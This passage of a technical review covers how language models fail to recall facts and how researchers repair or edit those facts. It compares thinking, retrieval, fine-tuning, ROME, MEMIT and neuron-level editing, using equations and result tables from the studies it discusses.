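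Even when an error is diagnosed as a recall failure, asking the model to think may not fix it. The Gemma 3 models are not specially trained to reason step by step. When Calderon and colleagues prompted them to do so, the models became more likely to produce the right answer at least once in eight tries but less likely to produce it consistently.

Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models or more training data for encoding failures, and better post-training for recall failures. They did not test retrieval on either. Missing facts make up at most about 16% of the strongest models' errors without thinking, so here too, sorting errors by type would gain little over turning thinking on for every question. A better reason to diagnose errors in these models is to avoid unnecessary thinking, since only 10% to 20% of the facts need it. But their test can't identify those facts when a user asks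 a question, because it requires the right answer and the article that contains it.

### Supplying the knowledge to both types

Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026), in *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, come closest to testing every fix on every type of error. They had models with a few billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions in medicine, law and mathematics, five times each. They labelled a question "always wrong" if the model got it right zero times, "rarely right" for one or two, "usually right" for three or four, and "always right" for five. They interpret always wrong to mean that the model lacks a fact, and sometimes right to mean that it has what it needs but chooses inconsistently between the options.

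They then applied six repairs to every question that four of the models had not always got right. Two repairs, switching on thinking and taking the majority vote of three answers (self-consistency), add no information. The other four add text that GPT-5 had written about groups of similar practice questions. One adds background knowledge, one adds a procedure, one adds common mistakes, and the "full instruction" adds all three. A repair counted as successful if three new answers were all correct.

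One question describes a woman with ulcerative colitis, a fever and a rigid, swollen abdomen, and asks for the next step. The right choice is a plain X-ray, but every model chose a colonoscopy or a CT scan every time. According to the background knowledge for similar questions, an X-ray is the first test and a colonoscopy could perforate the bowel. When the prompt included the full instructions, the smallest Qwen model chose the X-ray.

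Alkiek and colleagues subtracted from each method's repair rate the share of questions that three new answers with nothing added would have fixed anyway. Thinking and self-consistency then each repaired under 7% of the always-wrong questions in every subject, while background knowledge repaired 20% of them in medicine and about a tenth in law. Qwen 3.5 4B, the strongest model on the medical questions, was the one exception among the individual models. Before the subtraction, it got 19 of its 101 always-wrong questions right with thinking and 14 with background knowledge.

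As in the other two studies, one repair works much better on one type. But Alkiek and colleagues also give the repair rate of every fix on every type, along with the number of questions, so we can calculate the value of the diagnosis. The table below pools the four models and merges "rarely right" and "usually right" into "sometimes right". For each subject, it shows self-consistency and the added text that repaired the most always-wrong questions. The figures are shown before subtraction, which lowers every fix's figure by the same amount within a type and so cannot change which fix is best.

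| Subject and fix | Sometimes right, repaired | Always wrong, repaired | All repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, self-consistency | 53.3% | 4.9% | 39.1% |
| Medicine, full instruction | 55.7% | 25.6% | 46.9% |
| Law, self-consistency | 55.1% | 3.6% | 37.5% |
| Law, background knowledge | 31.8% | 10.8% | 24.6% |
| Mathematics, self-consistency | 67.7% | 3.7% | 51.0% |
| Mathematics, full instruction | 61.1% | 10.7% | 47.9% |

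In medicine, the full instruction is the best of the six fixes both for questions the model always gets wrong and for those it sometimes gets right, so sorting the errors by type would gain nothing. In law and mathematics, voting works best on questions the model sometimes gets right, and added text works best on those it always gets wrong. Sorting the errors gains 2.5 percentage points in law (12 questions out of 488) and 1.8 in mathematics over voting on everything. Both gains are probably too high, because the same questions were used to choose the fixes and to count the repairs.

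Finer sorting in medicine, which separates "usually right" from "rarely right" questions, raises the gain from nothing to 3 points because voting works best on the usually-right ones. An engineer could also skip the diagnosis and choose the fix by subject. Across all three subjects, this gains 2.3 points over giving every question the full instruction, while choosing by the two error types gains 1.7.

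These numbers help fill the gap in Simhi and colleagues' experiment, though only for small models and multiple-choice questions. Supplying knowledge does not necessarily do worse on errors where the model already seems to have the fact. In medicine it did slightly better than voting and clearly better than thinking, but in law it did much worse.

The gains are small partly because sorting can only match an error to a fix that works, and for most always-wrong questions there wasn't one. The best fix left about three quarters of these questions unrepaired in medicine and nearly nine tenths in law and mathematics. Some of the added text may have lacked the decisive fact. GPT-5 checked the instructions retrieved for the medical test questions and found that fact in 77% of cases, compared with 65% for ordinary textbook passages, which also helped less. So in many failures the model was probably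 given the fact and still chose the wrong option.

### One error, different labels

All three methods classify errors by the model's behaviour, but they would not always classify the same error the same way. Suppose a model always answers "The Stone Roses" when asked who first played at the Boardwalk, but correctly completes the Wikipedia passage about Oasis. Simhi and colleagues would count the fact as missing, since all six answers are wrong, and Alkiek and colleagues would also count it as missing. Calderon and colleagues would call the error a recall failure.

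Simhi and colleagues' group of missing facts therefore probably contains many facts that the models had stored. In WikiProfile, models produced many stored facts only with thinking or with the original passage, so the failure of a simple instruction to fix an error is weak evidence that the fact is absent. The steering experiment in *HACK* is the closest thing to an independent check, because steering gives the model no new facts. Its results support the labels on average, but steering can also change a wrong guess into a correct one by chance, so the experiment can't confirm the label for an individual error.

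Multiple choice causes the opposite mistake. A model that knows nothing about a five-option question and guesses at random has a 67% chance of picking the right answer at least once in five tries. Alkiek and colleagues would then count the question as one for which the model has the knowledge it needs. A model that gets such a question wrong every time does worse than chance, which suggests a firm preference for a wrong option more than a gap in its knowledge. That preference might be another reason supplying the fact so often fails.

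Each of these sorting methods also requires knowing the right answer. Developers have test sets, so they can use these methods to decide how to improve a model. The methods don't help in live use, where the right answer isn't known, because five identical answers could all be right or all be wrong.

### What fine-tuning does to each type

Developers who improve a model this way often use fine-tuning, where the difference between known and unknown facts matters mostly because of harmful side effects. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts with a more thorough version of the sampling test, which Simhi and colleagues later adapted. PaLM 2-S answered each question under ten different prompts, giving one greedy answer and 16 randomly sampled answers per prompt. A fact is highly known if every greedy answer is right,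 maybe known if some but not all are, weakly known if only sampled answers are ever right, and unknown if no answer is right.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on facts from a single category, and tested them on other facts from all four. The table gives the percentage of right answers. With early stopping, training ended when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, while full training ran for 50 passes.

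| Training facts | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known, early stopping | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Maybe known, early stopping | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Unknown, early stopping | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Unknown, full training | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

After training on facts it half knew, the model recalled other half-known facts almost 10 points better than after training on facts it knew well. This looks like a general fix for recall failures. No training set helped much with unknown facts outside it, which is unsurprising, since learning where one person was born does not reveal where another was. Once the model had fully learned the unknown facts in its training set, it gave wrong answers on nearly half of the facts it had known well.

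The damage came late. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of it, at the price of not learning most of the new facts. Across all mixtures of training data, Gekhman and colleagues found that a straight line fits test accuracy well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 · (share of examples unknown and learned)

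Learning an unknown fact thus hurts the model about as much as learning a known one helps it. That result came from only one model, but later studies found the same damage in others and looked for its cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after learning new facts, a model gives the new answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. *PRISM* (2026), a method for fine-tuning with fewer such errors, draws on 2024 work by Ghosal and colleagues. They found that training on poorly stored facts can make a model pay less attention to the subject of a question and give a generic answer, even where it has stored the right one. Trying to fix encoding failures can therefore cause recall failures.

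In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trace much of the damage to interference between similar names. They taught a model up to a million invented facts. When the facts were about things with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It forgot almost nothing when the names were random strings of characters. If the cause were limited capacity, the model should have forgotten in both cases.

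They also tested which parts of the network to train, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Ordinary fine-tuning taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Training only the MLP blocks gave almost the same result. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% of the known facts outside the training set. This fits the view that MLP blocks store facts. It also seems to make the diagnosis useful, since one would train only attention if the model has the facts and needs to learn how to answer, and the whole network if the facts are missing.

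However, Kaplan and colleagues found a method that nearly removes the need to choose. In self-distillation, the developer first trains the model briefly on known facts and saves a copy. Training then continues on all the facts, with a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from the copy's. The model came within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning at learning unknown facts and still answered 91% of the outside known facts correctly. Using self-distillation in every case, without checking which facts the model already has, would lower accuracy on old facts by about 2 points compared with training attention alone.

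## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Kaplan and colleagues only had to choose between training attention layers, MLP blocks or both. Knowledge editing needs a narrower choice, often of one matrix in one layer. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that knowing where a model stores an individual fact gives almost no help in choosing where to edit it, although the obvious approach is to make the change there.

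### Why the assumption looked safe

In causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, the MLP outputs with the largest average effect were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Attention outputs at that token had only about a quarter as much effect. Meng and colleagues then froze the MLP blocks at that token in their noisy state. Restoring a clean state in the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that those states matter because later MLP blocks process them.

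From this, Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism much like the enrichment and extraction steps that Yu and colleagues later used to sort errors. In this mechanism, MLP blocks in the middle layers supply what the model has memorized about the subject. If this is right, changing one of those blocks should change the fact. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this.

### How ROME changes one fact

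ROME edits the second matrix of an MLP block, W, and treats it as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of activations that enters W, and the value is the output Wk. Suppose that training stored many such pairs. If the matrix K holds their keys side by side and V holds their values, and training made the squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible, then W satisfies the standard least-squares condition:

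W·K·Kᵀ = V·Kᵀ

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a new key k\* that represents the Space Needle and a new value v\* that leads to "Paris". For the key, it runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations that enter W at the last token. For the value, it uses gradient descent to find an MLP output at that token that makes "Paris" likely. This step also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

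The new matrix Ŵ must map the new key exactly to the new value and disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

Solving this with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, adds one term to the earlier condition:

Ŵ·K·Kᵀ = V·Kᵀ + Λ·k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first condition from the second, and writing C for K·Kᵀ, gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The requirement that Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

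Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the output the editor wants and the block's current output. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. It changes the output for any other input k by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with the new key. C⁻¹ protects other facts by giving less weight to directions that many keys share. Since nobody knows which keys training stored, Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 activation vectors recorded on Wikipedia text.

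These equations work for any layer, whether or not it held the old fact. The search for v\* finds whatever output makes the layers above produce "Paris".

### How well the edits worked

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They used three main scores:

- efficacy, the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the true one
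- paraphrase success, the same share on reworded prompts
- neighbourhood success, the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as the physicist Robert Millikan, on which the true answer stays more probable than the inserted one

The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
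| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning changed the answers for many neighbours, and constrained fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases, but ROME did well on all three scores. ROME worked best when applied at the last token of the subject, and its edits carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

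Two details in the same paper should have raised doubts. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, in which case an edit would not have to be made where the old fact is stored. They also used 50 facts to search for the best layer to fine-tune, and the results were far from the traced layer. Constrained fine-tuning worked best in the first layer of both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, while ordinary fine-tuning worked best in the second layer of GPT-2 XL and the 22nd of GPT-J's 28 layers. The best layer to edit thus depended heavily on the editing method, even though the location of the facts did not change.

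### MEMIT and edits across several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands together. It drops the requirement that each new key map exactly to its value and minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as a strict and a relaxed version of the same objective. If K₁ holds the new keys, M₁ the new values, and R = M₁ − W·K₁ the differences still to make up, the change to the matrix is

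Δ = R·K₁ᵀ·(C₀ + K₁·K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ serves the same purpose as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the update protects old facts. A larger constant preserves more of the model's original behaviour but makes it recall the new facts less reliably.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. After tracing facts in GPT-J, Meng and colleagues chose layers 4 to 9, counting from one. For each fact, they first find the vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream h at layer 9, at the last token of the subject. They then work upwards from layer 4. With L as the top layer of the range, the matrix in layer l takes on this share of the remaining difference:

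(z − h) / (L − l + 1)

MEMIT spreads the change roughly equally across layers 4 to 9. Layer 4 supplies a sixth of the change. MEMIT then recomputes the activations, layer 5 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 9 supplies the rest.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbours. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, fell to about 50% on all three. Meng and colleagues also tried five sets of layers. The four sets in the region with strong tracing effects all did considerably better than the set among the late layers, and the team took this as confirmation that the causal analysis was important.

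However, edits to late layers may fail for a reason unrelated to storage. Both methods aim to change the output at the subject's last token, and attention heads must then carry the change to the end of the prompt. Few heads remain above a late layer to do this. Restoring a clean state at that token in a late layer has little effect for the same reason. Tracing and editing results can therefore agree on average even if an edit's success doesn't depend on where the model stores the fact.

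### Testing the assumption fact by fact

To separate these explanations, Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing on individual facts, using the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and about a tenth of CounterFact. Tracing starts from a correct answer, so they kept only the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and recorded the fraction of lost probability this recovered, using the token with the largest effect. For many facts, this fraction peaked outside layers 4 to 9, with some peaks in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

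They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default in GPT-J. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how far it moved the probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that scores for different facts are easier to compare. If p is the probability of the new, false answer, then

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

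An edit that raises "Sweden" from 2% to 90% as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid scores 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p after − p before| / (0.5 + |p before − 0.5|)

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit at that layer, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and rewrite score. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. If edits worked best where the model stores a fact, a larger tracing effect should have made facts easier to edit.

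Hase and colleagues then pooled the results from all layers and measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores was explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. Layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. They concluded that an engineer should ignore the trace and always edit at a layer that works well on average.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. The 94.7% and the size of the prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report together imply that the average score at layer 28 was close to zero. So nearly all of the variance that the layer explains comes from the difference between layer 28 and the other eight. An edit at layer 28 can hardly work, because there are no attention heads above it to carry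 a change at the subject to the end of the prompt. The correlations within single layers are better evidence against the assumption.

### Five editing problems and four methods

Tracing restores a right answer, while the usual edit inserts a wrong one, so the two might match better if the edit were more like the trace. Hase and colleagues tried five editing problems, all illustrated here with the university in Madrid:

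- Error Injection, the usual problem, raises the probability of a false answer such as "Sweden".
- Tracing Reversal raises the probability of whatever the model answered when the subject was noisy.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact Forcing raises the probability of "Spain" when the prompt contains the same noisy subject as in tracing.

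The editing methods were ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer and of five. Each table cell gives the percentage of variance in rewrite scores that the layer explains, then how many percentage points the tracing effect adds.

| Problem | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 |
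| Tracing Reversal | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 |

Tracing never adds more than 3.2 points. The Fact Erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since a fact's location should matter most when the goal is to remove it. Editing five layers, the same number that the traces restored, didn't strengthen the relationship between tracing results and editing success either.

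Tracing came closest to predicting which layer to edit in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy subject, because the other differences between the problems don't seem to matter. Results were similar whether the edit aimed at a false answer or the true one, and whether it raised or lowered a probability. In Fact Forcing, the edit and the trace both have to produce the right answer from the same damaged input, so it makes sense that the same layer would be useful for both. Even here, tracing accounts for only about 9% of the variance in edit success that the layer leaves unexplained, and less than 1% with ROME. The problem also has little practical use, because real prompts don't have random noise in the subject's vectors.

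### Was there any success left to predict?

A serious objection to the main experiment is that ROME succeeds almost everywhere. If nearly every edit at layer 6 scores 99%, no measurement can predict which ones will do better, and a correlation of −0.13 describes tiny differences near the top of the scale. The appendices include several tests where success can vary more.

ROME's edits work less well on paraphrases than on the edited prompt itself. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J, the new answer led the true one by 99 percentage points on the edited prompt but by only 74 on paraphrases. In Hase and colleagues' data, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's paraphrase scores, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. For neighbourhood scores, the layer explained 1.1% and tracing added half a percentage point. When Hase and colleagues averaged all three scores,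 stronger tracing effects went with somewhat lower scores at most layers, so the little that tracing adds there would mostly be a reason to avoid the traced layer.

The weaker methods don't support the assumption either. With constrained fine-tuning, the choice of layer explained all but about a quarter of the variance in Error Injection, and tracing accounted for less than 1% of that remainder. With MEMIT, the layer explained all but a third, and tracing's contribution was not statistically significant.

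A second dataset, ZSRE, consists of ordinary questions and provides a good test with ROME itself. Its rewrite scores within a layer typically differed from the average by about 16 points, compared with 7 on CounterFact, so there was clearly variation to predict. The scores' correlations with tracing were still close to zero.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing fails to predict edit success because a fact is spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of it. They looked at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and for ROME, tracing added 0.2 points on these. They also replaced tracing with a test that sets MLP outputs at the subject to zero and measures how much the probability of the right answer falls. This test avoids the added noise that Zhang and Nanda criticized, though it too can put a model into unnatural states. It did not predict edit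 success either. In GPT-2 XL, tracing added at most about 2 points, with the largest gain again in Fact Forcing.

The objection therefore weakens the headline numbers but not the conclusion. It also matters less to engineers than to scientists. If edits succeed at almost every layer, scientists can't learn much from them about where a fact is stored, but engineers don't need to locate the fact before editing it.

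The regressions pool different facts and don't control for how hard each one is to edit. Firmly stored facts might have strong traces and also be harder to edit, which could hide a weak benefit from editing at the traced layer. Comparing edits to the same fact at different layers would be a more direct test. Traces of single facts are also unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location led to layers 16, 12 and 20. Such noise would weaken any correlation, so a fact's true location might matter more than these results suggest, although an engineer has only the noisy trace to go by.

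### Why an edit can work where the fact is not

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information from other layers, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. A large enough addition in one layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten others. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture about the middle layers, but it covers most of the network.

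Hase and colleagues also see a difficulty with the idea that it doesn't matter where a fact enters the stream. Later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so the point of entry should matter. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of swapping layers, by Zhao and colleagues, to show that the order of layers matters little. Hase and colleagues cite the same study to show that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model. Both claims could be true if only some swaps are harmless.

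Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more detailed explanation for ROME. In the MLP blocks they analysed, the vector that enters the second matrix has four times as many dimensions as the output, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Some of these unused directions still differ from one subject to another. A rank-one edit can connect them to the output, creating a path to the new answer that the original model never used. This can work in any layer that receives information about the subject, including many that play no part in recalling the fact.

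A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact, although many earlier studies had used edits this way to confirm their findings. Hase and colleagues conclude that where a fact is traced and where to edit it are separate questions. Tracing measures where the model's states carry information about a fact during a run. Even an accurate trace may not help find where a change to the weights will produce the desired answer without harming other answers.

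The best layer to edit also depends on which harm one wants to avoid. One such harm is essence drift, in which an edit to one property changes what the subject is. For example, when constrained fine-tuning taught a model that Liberty Island is in Scotland, the model also began describing the island as a university campus. Hase and colleagues measured this drift by how much an edit lowered the probability the model assigned to its original descriptions of the subject. Edits to later layers generally caused less drift, although edits to earlier layers did better on most other measures.

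Tracing did contribute to the design of these methods by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues also found that editing attention layers worked considerably worse than editing MLP blocks. Hase and colleagues accept these findings as useful but caution that they too rest on averages over many facts.

### What this means for choosing a repair

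Hase and colleagues tested short English prompts with a single right completion on two models that were small by 2023 standards. They warn that larger models and other kinds of knowledge could behave differently. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) reports something similar for two newer models, using a close relative of ROME. On CounterFact, editing the single layer that worked best across all facts changed the answer in at least 99.9% of cases, so even choosing the best layer for each fact could have added almost nothing. Tracing and editing may be more closely related in other kinds of model. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits where tracing effects are larger, while *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a close match in one model and a much weaker one in another.

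None of Hase and colleagues' edits repaired an error, because causal tracing works only on facts the model can already state. Most of the experiments replaced a right answer with another one, and the rest erased or reinforced it. In an encoding failure, the model has no stored fact to locate. In a recall failure, a researcher could trace the fact using a question the model answers correctly, then edit the model to correct its answer to the question it gets wrong, but Hase and colleagues did not try this.

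MEMIT's test on 10,000 true facts from ZSRE is closer to a real repair. The edits raised GPT-J's accuracy on questions about these facts from 26.4% to 96.7%, and the edited model also answered 89.7% of paraphrased questions correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed (27.0% before and 26.6% after). Meng and colleagues edited the same six layers for every fact and did not check which facts GPT-J had already stored. They therefore repaired most of these errors without diagnosing the kind or location of each one.

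The kind of error may still matter for repair, because these experiments compare edits only with other changes to the weights, not with retrieval, thinking or a better prompt. An engineer who knows that a fact is missing might still prefer retrieval, for example because the fact will soon change. The kind of error can also affect how to write the edit. ROME and MEMIT attach a new fact to its subject and work in one direction only, so inserting "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" does not insert the reverse. So if the Boardwalk error is a recall failure, strengthening the fact about Oasis would probably not help, and the engineer would need a separate edit with the Boardwalk as its subject.

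## Have later methods made localization useful for editing?

Hase and colleagues mainly tested one way of locating facts, causal tracing, and mostly scored edits on prompts close to the edited one. Localization might still help if researchers located something other than what causal tracing finds, or if they judged an edit by more than whether the model gives the new answer to a familiar prompt. Later studies have tried both. The most useful of them also made the same kind of edit at random locations, because localization is only useful for editing if it works better than choosing a location at random.

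### Good edits at random places

The worst result for localization concerns truthfulness rather than stored facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started with an existing steering method, inference-time intervention (ITI), on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. ITI trains a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds a vector to each chosen head's output, pointing from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, steering the chosen heads worked much better than steering random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect.

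That looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special. But ITI computes its vectors from the same activations as its probes, so a head with a poor probe may also get a noisy vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. In each layer, it adds this to the residual stream:

edit = (a·o) · W·b

Here o holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream, and a and b are trained vectors. Setting b to zero for all but the chosen heads confines the edit to those heads. Training raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones.

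Training edits on the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training them on every head, and far better than ITI. But training edits on the random sets of 16 often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that single head worked as well as editing every head, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

The other 19 heads did worse, so location still mattered for very small edits, but the probes didn't identify the good locations. The edits were also only partly local, because b is confined to the chosen heads but a can read from every head in the layer. An edit at a random head may therefore draw on heads the probes would have picked. This weakens the conclusion about where truthfulness is represented more than it weakens the practical lesson. An engineer who steers with simple averaged vectors should choose heads by probe,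 but one who can train the edit gets much better results and hardly needs the probe.

### Editing where a model looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing often locates the wrong components. Because it scores components by their effect on the output, it tends to favour the later ones that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Editing those could change the answer to one kind of prompt while leaving the fact available to others. Guo and colleagues instead target the earlier MLP blocks that look up the fact.

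They found these blocks in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B in two ways. For a set of 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8. For CounterFact, which has too many different answers for such probes, they used patching to find first the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then the MLP blocks that supply those components with information. They fine-tuned only the chosen blocks.

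Every choice of components worked about equally well on the prompts used for training, but the results differed when Guo and colleagues asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question. In one task, they edited models to give 16 or 64 athletes a new, false sport. In the main comparison, models with edited lookup blocks chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at components chosen by causal tracing or models trained in full. Editing the lookup blocks also gave the best multiple-choice results on CounterFact.

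Another task was to make the model forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the model still gave the old answer, along with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Weights trained | Old answer, original prompt | Old answer, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
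| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Causal tracing did far worse than no localization. The lookup blocks did best, but their lead over the whole model means less than it seems to, because training the whole model may already have made the model choose the old answer less often than chance. Chance would be 25% if the question offered the same four sports as the editing tasks. The random components may have failed partly because of poor settings, since Guo and colleagues reused causal tracing's settings for them but tuned the learning rate for the lookup blocks, causal tracing and the whole model.

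They also tested whether the old facts would return by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asking about the other half. Models edited at the locations chosen by causal tracing regained up to 63% of the old answers, while those edited at the lookup blocks regained about 20%. But according to an appendix, training the whole model, all MLP blocks or random components was also "competitive" on this test. On CounterFact, no edited model regained more than 7%. Editing the lookup blocks therefore resists relearning clearly better than editing guided by causal tracing, but not clearly better than editing without regard to location.

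Guo and colleagues say their results qualify Hase and colleagues' conclusion, and on rephrasing they are right. An edit almost anywhere in the model can succeed but work only for one format, and knowing where the model looks facts up helps to avoid this. However, Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact, while Guo and colleagues chose one set of blocks for a whole group of facts. An engineer could choose the blocks once per model and then edit the same ones every time, without diagnosing individual errors.

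### Neurons and side effects

Localization could also help by limiting unintended changes to other facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* describes a side effect of ROME that many tests miss. If an editor changes the next host city of the Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the edited model may also name Los Angeles as the previous host. ROME attaches its change to the subject, so other questions about the Olympics can trigger it. CounterFact's neighbourhood questions don't detect this problem because they are about other subjects.

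*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduces FiNE, an editor that works on single neurons in the MLP blocks. For each token t of the old answer, it scores every neuron i by how strongly that neuron pushes the model towards the token:

score = q_i · (W_u·W_out)_{t,i}

Here q_i is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt, W_out is the second matrix of the MLP block, and W_u turns the residual stream into token scores. This is the logit lens applied to one neuron. FiNE picks about 20 neurons per fact and trains a change to each one's output weights.

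To test the localization step, the study repeated the edits with random neurons and ran ROME without causal tracing. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. "Alias" is the share of right answers when the question uses another name for the subject, and "other facts" is the share of answers about the subject's other properties that stayed the same.

| Method | Edit succeeds | Alias | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
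| ROME | 99.4% | 74.6% | 41.9% |
| ROME without tracing | 96.1% | 72.6% | 55.7% |
| FiNE | 100% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| FiNE with random neurons | 100% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

FiNE protects other facts far better than ROME, but editing random neurons instead keeps about seven eighths of that gain. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than finding the right neurons, perhaps from changing only about 81,000 weights, compared with ROME's 59 million. ROME even did less damage without causal tracing. On Llama-2-7B, random neurons also protected other facts nearly as well as chosen ones (89.4% against 92.6%). On GPT-J, random neurons did slightly better than chosen ones, but only 86% of those edits succeeded, and failed edits can't do much damage.

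Choosing the neurons helped more with aliases, raising the score by 11 points on Llama-3-8B, 16 on Llama-2-7B and 30 on GPT-J. This is surprising, since FiNE was meant to reduce side effects by locating facts more precisely. Like Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice results, these gains suggest that localization mostly helps an edit work when the question is asked in other ways. However, models edited with FiNE repeat themselves more than those edited with ROME.

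### Which units contain an edit

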